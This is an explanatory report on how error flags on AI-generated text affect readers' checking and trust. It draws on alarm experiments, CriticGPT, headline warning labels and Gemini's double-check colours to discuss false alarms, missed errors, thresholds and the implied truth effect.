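Quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 84–86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those who had no help. Across all 280 sentences, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

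This result helps to explain why the panel in the quiz experiment seemed harmless. GPT-5 was nearly always right about the sentences there, so its reasons seldom misled anyone. On difficult sentences, the same kind of panel could persuade readers to accept a false alarm. Jain and colleagues deliberately chose the sentences on which their fact-checker was least certain, so the balance would be different with a more accurate one. But a tool's designers usually can't know in advance which of its explanations are wrong, while a reader can compare a quotation with the statement. The translation study by Ki and colleagues also found that decisions improved more with aids that let people compare meanings for themselves than with a written assessment.

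The best amount of information may also depend on how experienced the checker is. Jain and colleagues later repeated part of their experiment with people from the same pool, who had improved at the task and were right on 82.7% of sentences in the full collection without help, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than no help. U-Lens lets people choose between short and detailed explanations, but Mei and colleagues did not test whether that choice improves checking.

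## What false alarms and missed errors do to trust and checking

The detector in the quiz experiment missed no errors and raised few false alarms, but readers of ordinary AI text will encounter many missed errors and false alarms. In an experiment with audible alarms, false alarms did more harm than missed failures because they made people respond more slowly to true alarms and relax less when the alarm was silent. Direct evidence on AI text is limited, but it suggests that wrong flags can cancel the benefit of flagging.

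### Compliance and reliance

People leave the building when a smoke alarm sounds and sleep soundly when it doesn't. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls the first response *compliance* and the second *reliance*. For AI text, compliance means checking a flagged sentence and reliance means leaving an unflagged one unchecked. (Reliance has a broader meaning in *over-reliance*.) One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance, because they make the alarm less believable, and missed signals to reduce only reliance, because they make silence less reassuring.

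Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a drifting target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. If the gauge left its permitted range, the student had to press a key. This happened in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group of eight had no alarm, and the other three groups had a spoken alarm:

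- The perfect alarm sounded for all 40 failures and at no other time.
- The alarm prone to false alarms sounded for all 40 failures, but also in 32 of the 40 trials without one.
- The alarm prone to misses never sounded falsely, but it sounded for only eight of the 40 failures.

The researchers told students which kind of mistake to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had responded correctly.

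| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to respond to a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to respond when the alarm rightly sounded | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Skill at telling failures from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Joystick error before any alarm or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

(The paper gives the first two joystick figures the other way round, but it also describes the perfect alarm as helpful, so they appear to be swapped.)

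False alarms damaged compliance. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect alarm, probably because they read the gauge first. False alarms also damaged reliance. The alarm never missed a failure, so these students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. They evidently kept looking at it, since their joystick error was about two and a half times that of the perfect-alarm group. They did worse on both tasks than students who had no alarm.

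Missed failures reduced only reliance. Students whose alarm missed failures watched the gauge themselves and overlooked just 5% of the failures that the alarm missed. When the alarm sounded, they responded as fast as the perfect-alarm group.

Each group had eight students or fewer, so the size of these effects is uncertain, and the difference in joystick error between the two faulty alarms was not significant. One alarm also sounded in 72 trials and the other in eight, so some of the harm may have come from the interruptions. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and then lose confidence in the alarm as a whole. Most later experiments on alarms have found the same asymmetry, though misses also reduced compliance a little in at least one.

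Lower reliance can help readers. If false alarms have made someone suspicious of a whole AI report, they might more carefully read the unflagged sentences, some of which will be wrong. By contrast, the students who kept watching the gauge while the alarm was silent wasted their attention, because that alarm missed nothing.

### Reversed flags on AI answers

Kamei and colleagues followed their four-display experiment with a small test of wrong flags. The same 12 people answered questions about 20 new AI answers, using the two-colour display. For ten of the answers, the researchers reversed the detector's labels, which presumably flagged correct sentences and left incorrect ones unflagged. People got 78.6% of the questions right with reversed labels and 90.0% with the original ones (p = 0.04). Each person answered 30 questions of each kind, so they made about six mistakes on average with reversed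 labels and three with the original ones.

The reversed and original labels were on different AI answers, and the ten with reversed labels may have had harder questions. Ten answers are too few for differences in difficulty to even out reliably. The test also came last, after each person had completed 80 tasks. Scores with the same display were 87.5% in the main experiment and 84.3% across all 20 answers in the final test (p = 0.23), and tiredness or practice could explain part of any difference.

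Nobody saw these 20 answers without flags, so the test can't show whether reversed flags are worse than none. People scored 78.6% with reversed flags, almost the same as the 78.1% scored with plain text in the main experiment. If the questions in both tests were equally hard, reversed flags removed the benefit of flagging but didn't make people less accurate than they would have been with plain text. The source documents were one click away and the instructions had warned that flags could be wrong, both of which may have limited the harm.

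People probably could not tell which answers had reversed labels. They showed no clear tendency to open the sources more often or spend longer on those answers. They had also just completed 60 tasks with accurate flags, so they had good reason to trust the display. Someone who had used a poor detector for weeks might ignore its flags and do better.

An answer with reversed labels contains both false alarms and missed errors, so the test can't show which caused the harm. To find out, researchers would have to copy each answer, add false alarms to some copies, remove correct flags from others, remove all flags from the rest, and randomly assign the copies to readers.

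### Mistakes that people can see

An experiment with pictures tested the two kinds of mistake separately. de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024), in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, asked online workers to count the sea creatures in aquarium photographs. Some saw plain photographs, while others saw a red box around each creature, supposedly drawn by an automatic detector. To simulate false alarms, the researchers doubled the number of boxes by adding some at random places, which gave a precision of 50%. To simulate misses, they removed half of the boxes, which gave a recall of 50%. About 36 people took part in each condition and then answered 12 questions about their trust in the detector.

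| | No boxes | Perfect boxes | False alarms | Missed creatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the detector (out of 100) | – | 63.7 | 28.8 | 23.9 |
| Average counting error | 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Seconds per photograph | 18.6 | 17.0 | 21.9 | 17.9 |

Compared with perfect boxes, false alarms and missed errors both cut trust by more than half and made counts significantly less accurate. Only false alarms significantly slowed people down. The researchers compared each kind of mistake only with perfect boxes, not with the other kind. By a rough calculation, the five-point difference in trust between the two kinds could be due to chance.

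On average, people with faulty boxes still counted more accurately than people without any, yet they gave the detector very low trust ratings. Trust was higher, at 62.5, when the boxes were only slightly out of place. Those boxes did not make counts less accurate, though people took longer. A hallucination flag that starts a few words too early may be similarly harmless, but the study did not test this.

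Missed creatures hurt trust at least as much as false alarms in this experiment because anyone could see a fish without a box as easily as a box around empty water. The students with the gauge also saw misses reported on screen after every trial. A missed error in prose has no such signal. If an AI report gives a company's founding year as 1987 when it should be 1978, the sentence reads just as well, and without a flag it looks like the correct sentences around it.

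Readers are therefore much more likely to notice a false alarm than a missed error. In the 100-sentence report with 14 flags, seven flags are false alarms, and there are three errors in the 86 unflagged sentences. A reader who checks only the flagged sentences finds all seven false alarms and none of the missed errors. Checking ten unflagged sentences at random as well gives the reader only a 31% chance of finding at least one missed error. This reader would probably conclude that the detector is too sensitive, though it also misses three of the ten errors.

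Experts are better able to notice errors that a detector misses. The translators in *QE4PE*, for example, noticed unflagged errors and stopped relying on the flags. Readers without that expertise are likely to judge a detector mainly by its false alarms, which gives developers a reason to reduce false alarms even if the detector then misses more errors.

### How OpenAI tuned the number of comments

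OpenAI faced this trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that looked for errors in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on ratings from paid human trainers, who reward bad answers if they overlook errors. It wanted CriticGPT to help them find those errors.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how CriticGPT critiqued code. Each comment in a critique was attached to a quoted passage of code, much like a flag with an explanation. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files in the folder "/safedir", and it checked whether a file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged that files in a folder such as "/safedir-old" would also pass. It then flagged that the program opened files only for reading, which was a minor point at most.

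The researchers trained CriticGPT mostly on code into which trainers had inserted subtle bugs. The trainers ranked several critiques of each program, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. To write a new critique, the system produced 28 candidates and chose the one with the highest total:

total = predicted quality + length setting × number of comments

Suppose one candidate critique has two comments and a predicted quality of 2.0, and another has four comments and a predicted quality of 1.4. With a length setting of 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.8, so the shorter critique wins. With a setting of 0.5, they are 3.0 and 3.4, so the longer one wins. The researchers tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five comments.

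Longer critiques were more likely to cover every serious bug, but also more likely to include a trivial complaint or a problem that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between recall and precision. They could choose any balance between the two without retraining the model, but did not know which would help trainers most.

People also reviewed code with and without CriticGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Those using CriticGPT started from its comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. Their critiques also contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. Reviewers often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so they probably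 helped mainly by removing false alarms.

On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, other trainers preferred a critique by a person and CriticGPT together to an unaided person's 60% of the time. The figure for CriticGPT's critique alone was 63%, so adding a person did not make the critiques more popular. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that invented problems sometimes led trainers to mislabel answers.

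A critique that people prefer may not help them make a better decision. In a separate test, trainers had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and they could not run the code. CriticGPT's comments did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic to find, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution.

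CriticGPT did better on answers that a first trainer had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it criticised such an answer, reviewers agreed 24% of the time that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second person rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time, though the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT criticised. In the other three quarters or so of those criticised answers, reviewers followed up the criticism and found nothing so serious.

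### Fewer comments for working developers

CriticGPT's successor reviews proposed changes to whole software projects, and its designers put precision first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms, however many bugs it could find. In their view, a comment is worth showing only if this value is positive:

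P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would waste an hour later on, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm uses up the equivalent of another five in lost concentration and goodwill. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than about a 15% chance of being right. If catching a style problem would save only six minutes, the chance has to exceed 91%. Comments should therefore have different thresholds depending on how much time they could save, and flags on a drug dose and on an adjective should probably have different thresholds too.

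Developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the tool's comments. On changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, the tool commented 36% of the time, and the developers acted on 46% of those comments. These figures are only a rough guide to how often the comments were right, because a developer may make a harmless change to satisfy the tool or ignore a correct comment. They also don't count the bugs the tool missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments "as a guarantee of safety".

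*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gives some reason for that worry. In its experiment with 29 professional developers, reviewers who started from an AI review accepted most of its points as valid. They then focused on the places it had flagged and searched less elsewhere. They did not save time, and they were no more confident in their reviews.

### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors give each sentence a score and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes a detector stricter, so it flags fewer sentences. The next table compares the detector from the 100-sentence example with a stricter and a looser one, using invented but plausible numbers. As before, ten of the sentences are wrong.

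| | Stricter | Original | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged sentences to check | 5 | 14 | 35 |
| Errors among them | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| False alarms | 1 | 7 | 26 |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 26% |
| Recall | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Errors left in unflagged text | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Time to check every flag, at three minutes each | 15 minutes | 42 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |

As the detector gets looser, it finds more errors, but each extra error takes more checks to find. Going from the stricter detector to the original one adds nine checks and finds three more errors, or three checks per extra error. Going from the original to the looser one adds 21 checks and finds two more errors, or about ten checks per extra error. At three minutes a check, the looser detector is worth using if keeping an error out of the final text is worth more than about half an hour of the reader's time. It surely is for a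 medical leaflet, but perhaps not for internal meeting notes.

This calculation assumes that people check every flag. If 26 of 35 flags are false alarms, many people won't. Someone who checked a random 40% of the looser detector's flags would make 14 checks and find between three and four errors on average, while the same number of checks would cover all of the original detector's flags and find seven. To find seven with the looser detector, a reader would have to check about 78% of its flags. The alarm experiment can't show how much less often people would check flags in AI text, so a developer would have to measure that.

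A threshold can also determine which sentences people see. Jain and colleagues had people judge only the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which their AI fact-checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and let the AI decide the rest. This combination was right on 89.3% of the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of people alone. When people had search results and quotations to help them, the combination was right on 91.3%.

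Passing more sentences to people helped only up to a point. Above a threshold of about 0.74, people and the AI together did no better than the AI alone, because people were also judging sentences that the AI usually judged more accurately. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on these sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

A stricter detector misses more errors, and its users are unlikely to notice. In the table, it leaves six errors among 95 unflagged sentences, twice as many as the original detector. But four of its five flags are correct, so a reader who checks them will probably trust the detector and may see little reason to check the other 95 sentences.

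## Whether readers take unflagged text as checked

Readers who see flags on a few sentences may assume that the others have been checked. In research on news headlines, warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings, which is called the *implied truth effect*. For flagged AI text, the most direct evidence is a few remarks by users. Whether flags still help overall depends mainly on the detector's recall and on how carefully people would have read without flags.

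### Warnings on some of the false headlines

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 24 political headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true and half came from fabricated stories. One group saw no warnings. The other saw Facebook's then-new label, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on six of the 12 false headlines. People rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1.

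| Average accuracy rating | No warnings | Warnings on half of the false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a warning | – | 0.187 |
| False headlines without a warning | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True headlines (no warning) | 0.530 | 0.542 |

The warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by 0.033 and raised belief in headlines without them by about 0.01. Both effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are very small. The researchers suspect many people overlooked the warnings or did not understand them. When they asked some of the people who had seen warnings what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said fact-checkers had checked the headline and found it true.

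The second experiment used a more conspicuous mark, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Its 1,568 participants had all said they were willing to share political content on social media. Each saw 16 false and 16 true headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one. One group saw no stamps, a second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third saw those stamps and also "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines.

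| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

With "FALSE" stamps alone, people became 13.7 points less willing to share a stamped false headline and 6.4 points more willing to share an unstamped one. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed the second effect. It also cut the share of people who believed that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines from 38.3% to 16.0%.

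The stamps still did more good than harm. Averaged over all 16 false headlines, stamped or not, willingness to share fell from about 30% without stamps to 21% with "FALSE" stamps and 17% with both kinds. Willingness to share true headlines rose slightly in both groups with stamps. But when some true headlines had "TRUE" stamps, people were less willing to share the unstamped true ones than if there had been no stamps at all.

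These results come from one research team, and the participants only imagined sharing. They also had nothing to check a headline against, whereas a reader of AI text may have a source document. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) summarizes earlier work in which general warnings lowered belief in true news as well as false news, roughly the opposite of an implied truth effect. People may also respond less outside experiments. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites a study of Twitter in which warning labels made no overall difference to how people interacted with posts. The headline experiments are good evidence that the implied truth effect can occur, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how large it is in AI text.

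### Why some added trust is reasonable

People can show an implied truth effect without reasoning incorrectly, as Pennycook and colleagues demonstrate with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. For example, participants in their second experiment read that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines. In the group where "FALSE" was the only stamp, they also read that a headline without a stamp was either unchecked or true.

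Suppose someone expects half of the 32 headlines to be false, and assumes that the fact-checkers make no mistakes:

1. The fact-checkers check 12 of the 16 false headlines and 12 of the 16 true ones.
2. They stamp "FALSE" on the 12 false headlines they have checked.
3. That leaves 20 headlines without a stamp: 12 that they found to be true, four true ones that they did not check, and four false ones that they did not check.
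4. The chance that an unstamped headline is false is therefore 4 in 20, or 20%, compared with 50% before any stamps appeared.

If the fact-checkers also stamp "TRUE" on the 12 true headlines they have checked, only eight headlines have no stamp. Four of those are false, so the chance is back to 50% and there is no reason for added trust. In general, if *p* is the share of headlines that are false and *c* is the share that fact-checkers have checked, then with warnings alone:

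chance that an unmarked headline is false = *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)]

This is lower than *p* whenever fact-checkers have checked anything and some headlines are true. The effect has the same direction in the full model, which also allows for mistakes by the fact-checkers. People who thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines were therefore right about 12 of the 20, according to the experiment's instructions.

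The same reasoning applies to the 100-sentence AI report. Before flagging, each sentence has a 10% chance of containing an error. After flagging, the chance is 50% for a flagged sentence and 3 in 86, about 3.5%, for an unflagged one. A reader who trusts the unflagged sentences somewhat more than before is using the detector correctly.

Readers can go wrong by treating a 3.5% chance of error as zero. This does little harm to someone who needs a single fact from the report, but a person who signs the whole report depends on all 86 unflagged sentences. If each had an independent 3.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be about 5%.

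Readers can also wrongly assume that a detector checked every unflagged sentence. If a detector examines only numbers and dates, the lack of a flag on a sentence about a company's strategy gives readers no more reason to trust it. Some detectors also miss certain kinds of errors, such as those the model repeats with confidence, and readers can't tell that they do.

The unflagged text may also be much less reliable than in this example. In the sample that human judges checked for Zhang and colleagues, flagging the fifth of the spans that their detector rated most suspect would catch only about 55% of the errors and leave 10.5% of the unflagged spans wrong. Flagging three fifths would still leave 6.3% of the rest wrong, and few readers would tolerate that many flags.

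### When flags help overall

Flags help people find the errors that they cover, but may make people less likely to find the others. They increase the total number of errors caught if

*r* × *f* + (1 − *r*) × *u* > *b*

Here *r* is the detector's recall, *f* is the share of flagged errors the reader catches, *u* is the share of unflagged errors the reader catches, and *b* is the share of all errors the reader would catch without flags.

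Suppose a reader would catch half of the errors in a plain text. With flags, the reader catches 90% of the flagged errors but only 20% of the unflagged ones. These numbers are invented for illustration. A detector with 70% recall then helps, because the reader catches 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69% of the errors instead of 50%. A stricter detector with 40% recall does slight harm, because the total falls to 48%. The break-even recall is

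(*b* − *u*) ÷ (*f* − *u*) = (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 43%

How much recall a detector needs depends heavily on the reader. The next table adds two more invented readers.

| | Caught without flags (*b*) | Flagged errors caught (*f*) | Unflagged errors caught (*u*) | Break-even recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who seldom checks | 10% | 90% | 5% | 6% |
| Reader who catches half | 50% | 90% | 20% | 43% |
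| Careful reader | 80% | 95% | 50% | 67% |

Almost any detector helps someone who seldom checks AI text, because flags can't make that reader check much less. Flags are more likely to backfire with careful readers, such as professional editors, if they lead those readers to check unflagged text less closely. If careful readers still catch as many unflagged errors as before, even a detector with low recall will help them.

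Pennycook and colleagues make a similar calculation for headlines. They estimate that warnings would increase average belief in false news, and its spread, if fewer than a third of false headlines carried one. In the sharing experiment, the break-even point is about 32%, where the 13.7-point drop for false headlines with warnings would balance the 6.4-point rise for the other 68%. The accuracy ratings in the first experiment give a lower break-even point, about 21%. The researchers add that the effect on unmarked headlines might be smaller if people believed that fact-checkers had left most headlines unchecked.

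The condition gives every error equal weight and does not account for time. A detector that catches ten wrong adjectives but misses a wrong drug dose could meet the condition and still make a leaflet more dangerous. A detector that falls short by a point or two might still be worth having if it saves an hour of reading.

A low value of *u* doesn't prove an implied truth effect either, because the errors a detector misses may also be hard for people to notice, such as a plausible date in a smooth sentence. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare the same errors in two versions of a text, one with flags elsewhere and one with no flags.

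### What users of flagged prose report

The clearest description of the effect in running text comes from *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025), a study in which eighteen people tried a browser extension. The extension uses a language model to highlight fallacies in forum comments and suggest searches and questions about the highlighted passages. One participant worried that others would "just focus on the highlighted portion and stop thinking for themselves", and might conclude that everything else was accurate.

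This participant was predicting what other people would do, and the study did not measure whether they did it. The comments were also written by people, and a fallacy is different from a false statement, since a comment can argue badly for something true or contain a false figure without a fallacy. Even so, three participants thought they had dismissed some content as false because it contained a fallacy. If readers assume that content highlighted for a weak argument is false, some may also assume that content without a highlight is true.

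In the test of U-Lens, the tool with a ranked list of suspect statements, one participant told Mei and colleagues, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". Another said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". But participants could check only five statements, so it made sense to use their checks on the marked ones. They may have ignored unmarked sentences because of this limit, not because they believed the tool had approved them.

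Marks had the opposite effect on at least one person, who said that U-Lens could add work when there was no hurry, because it prompted a search for problems in the parts "that were not boxed". Of the 18 participants, 13 said that the tool drew attention to details they would normally have assumed to be correct. That suggests they would have caught few of those errors in plain text, which would make it easier for flags to help overall.

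These remarks describe two problems. Readers may give unflagged text less attention, or they may read it and believe it more. A label explaining what the tool has checked could correct a false belief, but it wouldn't make anyone read a paragraph they had decided to skip. Zhang and colleagues are concerned mainly with belief. They warn that a person who sees a partly highlighted answer "may reasonably infer that the unhighlighted remainder has been checked", and they advise designers to avoid any display that implies this. They did not test their detector on readers, so the warning is their judgment about how people would use it.

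Evidence from related tasks is mixed. Professional developers who started from an AI code review searched less outside the places it had flagged, but translators who reviewed AI error marks added nearly two marks of their own for each existing one. The translators' whole task was to find errors, and they could compare every sentence with the original. People finishing a report or choosing a car have less reason to keep searching once they have dealt with the flags.

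Neither Lim and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues report how many unflagged errors people caught. The published results of the business-report experiment and the quiz with reversed labels don't isolate the effect either.

A direct test would randomly assign readers to different versions of the same AI texts, which would contain known errors. For a given error, some readers would see it flagged, others would see flags only on other errors, and the rest would see no flags. Comparing the last two groups would show whether flags elsewhere change how often readers catch an unflagged error. Reliably detecting a fall in that rate from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 independent judgments in each group, far more than a study with 12 or 18 participants can easily supply. The researchers would also need to record which sentences people checked and ask what they thought a missing flag meant, to tell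 whether readers paid less attention to unflagged text or were more inclined to believe it.

### Showing what the tool has checked

The "TRUE" stamps in the headline experiment suggest one remedy, which is to mark confirmed text as well as doubtful text. Suppose a tool compares the 100-sentence report with reliable sources. It flags the same 14 sentences as before, but also sorts the other 86 into those for which it found support and those it could not check:

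| | Sentences | Wrong | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| Not checked | 26 | 2 | 8% |
| Confirmed | 60 | 1 | 2% |

After dealing with the flags, a reader who checked the 26 sentences in the middle row would find two of the three remaining errors. Without the extra marks, the reader would have to check about 57 of the 86 unflagged sentences to find two, on average.

This remedy has drawbacks. In the business reports, purple marks on confirmed terms seem to have slowed writers down considerably. A "confirmed" mark on a wrong sentence could also do more harm than no mark. The headline experiment did not test this because its stamps were always right. However, marking whole chatbot answers as high-confidence raised people's ratings of wrong answers about as much as their ratings of right ones.

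A tool could convey the same information with less colour by marking the 26 unchecked sentences in grey and leaving the 60 confirmed ones plain. All unmarked text would then have passed a check. Designers would have to test whether readers understood the grey. In the biography experiment at IBM, marking doubtful text in orange gave readers the same information as marking sound text in blue, but the two displays produced different results.

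Both versions need a detector that compares the text with something outside it. A tool that turned words green just because they were probable would encourage the misunderstanding that the marks are supposed to prevent.

Google has offered a display with three states to the public. Its "double-check" feature, first in the chatbot Bard and then in Bard's successor, Gemini, ran statements from an answer through Google Search and coloured them. An older help page from Google explains the result:

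- Green meant that the search had found content that was likely similar to the statement.
- Orange meant that it had found content that was likely different, or had found nothing relevant.
- No colour meant that there was too little information to evaluate the statement, or that the statement was not meant to convey a fact.

The help page therefore warned readers against taking uncoloured text as checked. The display itself was less clear, because greetings, opinions and factual claims that the search couldn't evaluate were all left uncoloured. Someone who had not read the explanation could easily assume that a plain sentence between two green ones was fine. According to Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of design examples, a pop-up explained the colours, but the tool also displayed "Check completed" when it finished, which could suggest that it had checked the whole answer.

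Orange was ambiguous too, because it covered both contradicted statements and some for which the search had found nothing. A reader should probably correct the first kind, but the second may be true but obscure. Green meant only that similar content existed online, and a web page can contain the same mistake as the chatbot. The link beside a green statement was not necessarily a source that Gemini had used.

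It is unclear whether Google still supports the feature. In September 2024, Google (2024) still recommended it for verifying Gemini's answers. In April 2025, Android Authority (2025) reported that Gemini was starting to show a "Sources" button that opens a list of links. The current version of Google's help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes that button and links within the answer but does not mention double-checking or colours. However, a May 2026 video tutorial by Thoughts Brewing, which makes business videos, still demonstrated the coloured check.

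Links avoid the problem of uncoloured text but can create a similar one, because a list of sources under an answer doesn't show which statements they support, and readers may assume they cover all of them. Mei and colleagues recommend that tools state clearly what they have and have not checked, and let people switch between checking the marked statements and reviewing the full text. A tool with a known recall could also estimate how many errors remain unmarked. "About three of the 86 unmarked sentences are probably wrong" is more useful to a reader deciding what to do than "AI can make mistakes". The estimate would be reliable only for texts similar to those the developers had tested the detector on.

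### Flags after a first reading

Marks and messages address what people believe about unflagged text. A tool could also keep people reading that text by hiding the flags until they have gone through the whole text once. Lim and colleagues propose this for Iffy-Or-Not, in a revised design that would put a small summary at the end of the text and show the highlights only when the reader clicked on the summary. One participant had asked for a similar control so as not to "immediately know the fallacies".

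Flags that appear only after the first reading can't distract anyone during it. Suppose a reader catches half of the errors in a plain text, and a detector has 70% recall. Once the flags appear, the reader catches 80% of the flagged errors missed the first time. The reader then catches 50% + (50% × 0.7 × 0.8) = 78% of all errors, compared with 69% when the flags are visible from the start.

That gain depends on how carefully people read when they know flags are coming. If they skim and catch only 30% of the errors the first time, the total falls to 69%, and the extra reading achieves nothing. Busy people may also click straight through to the flags. Lim and colleagues have not tested their design, and they also warn that people often resist correction once they have formed a view. A reader who has accepted a wrong sentence might be quicker to dismiss the flag on it as a false alarm.
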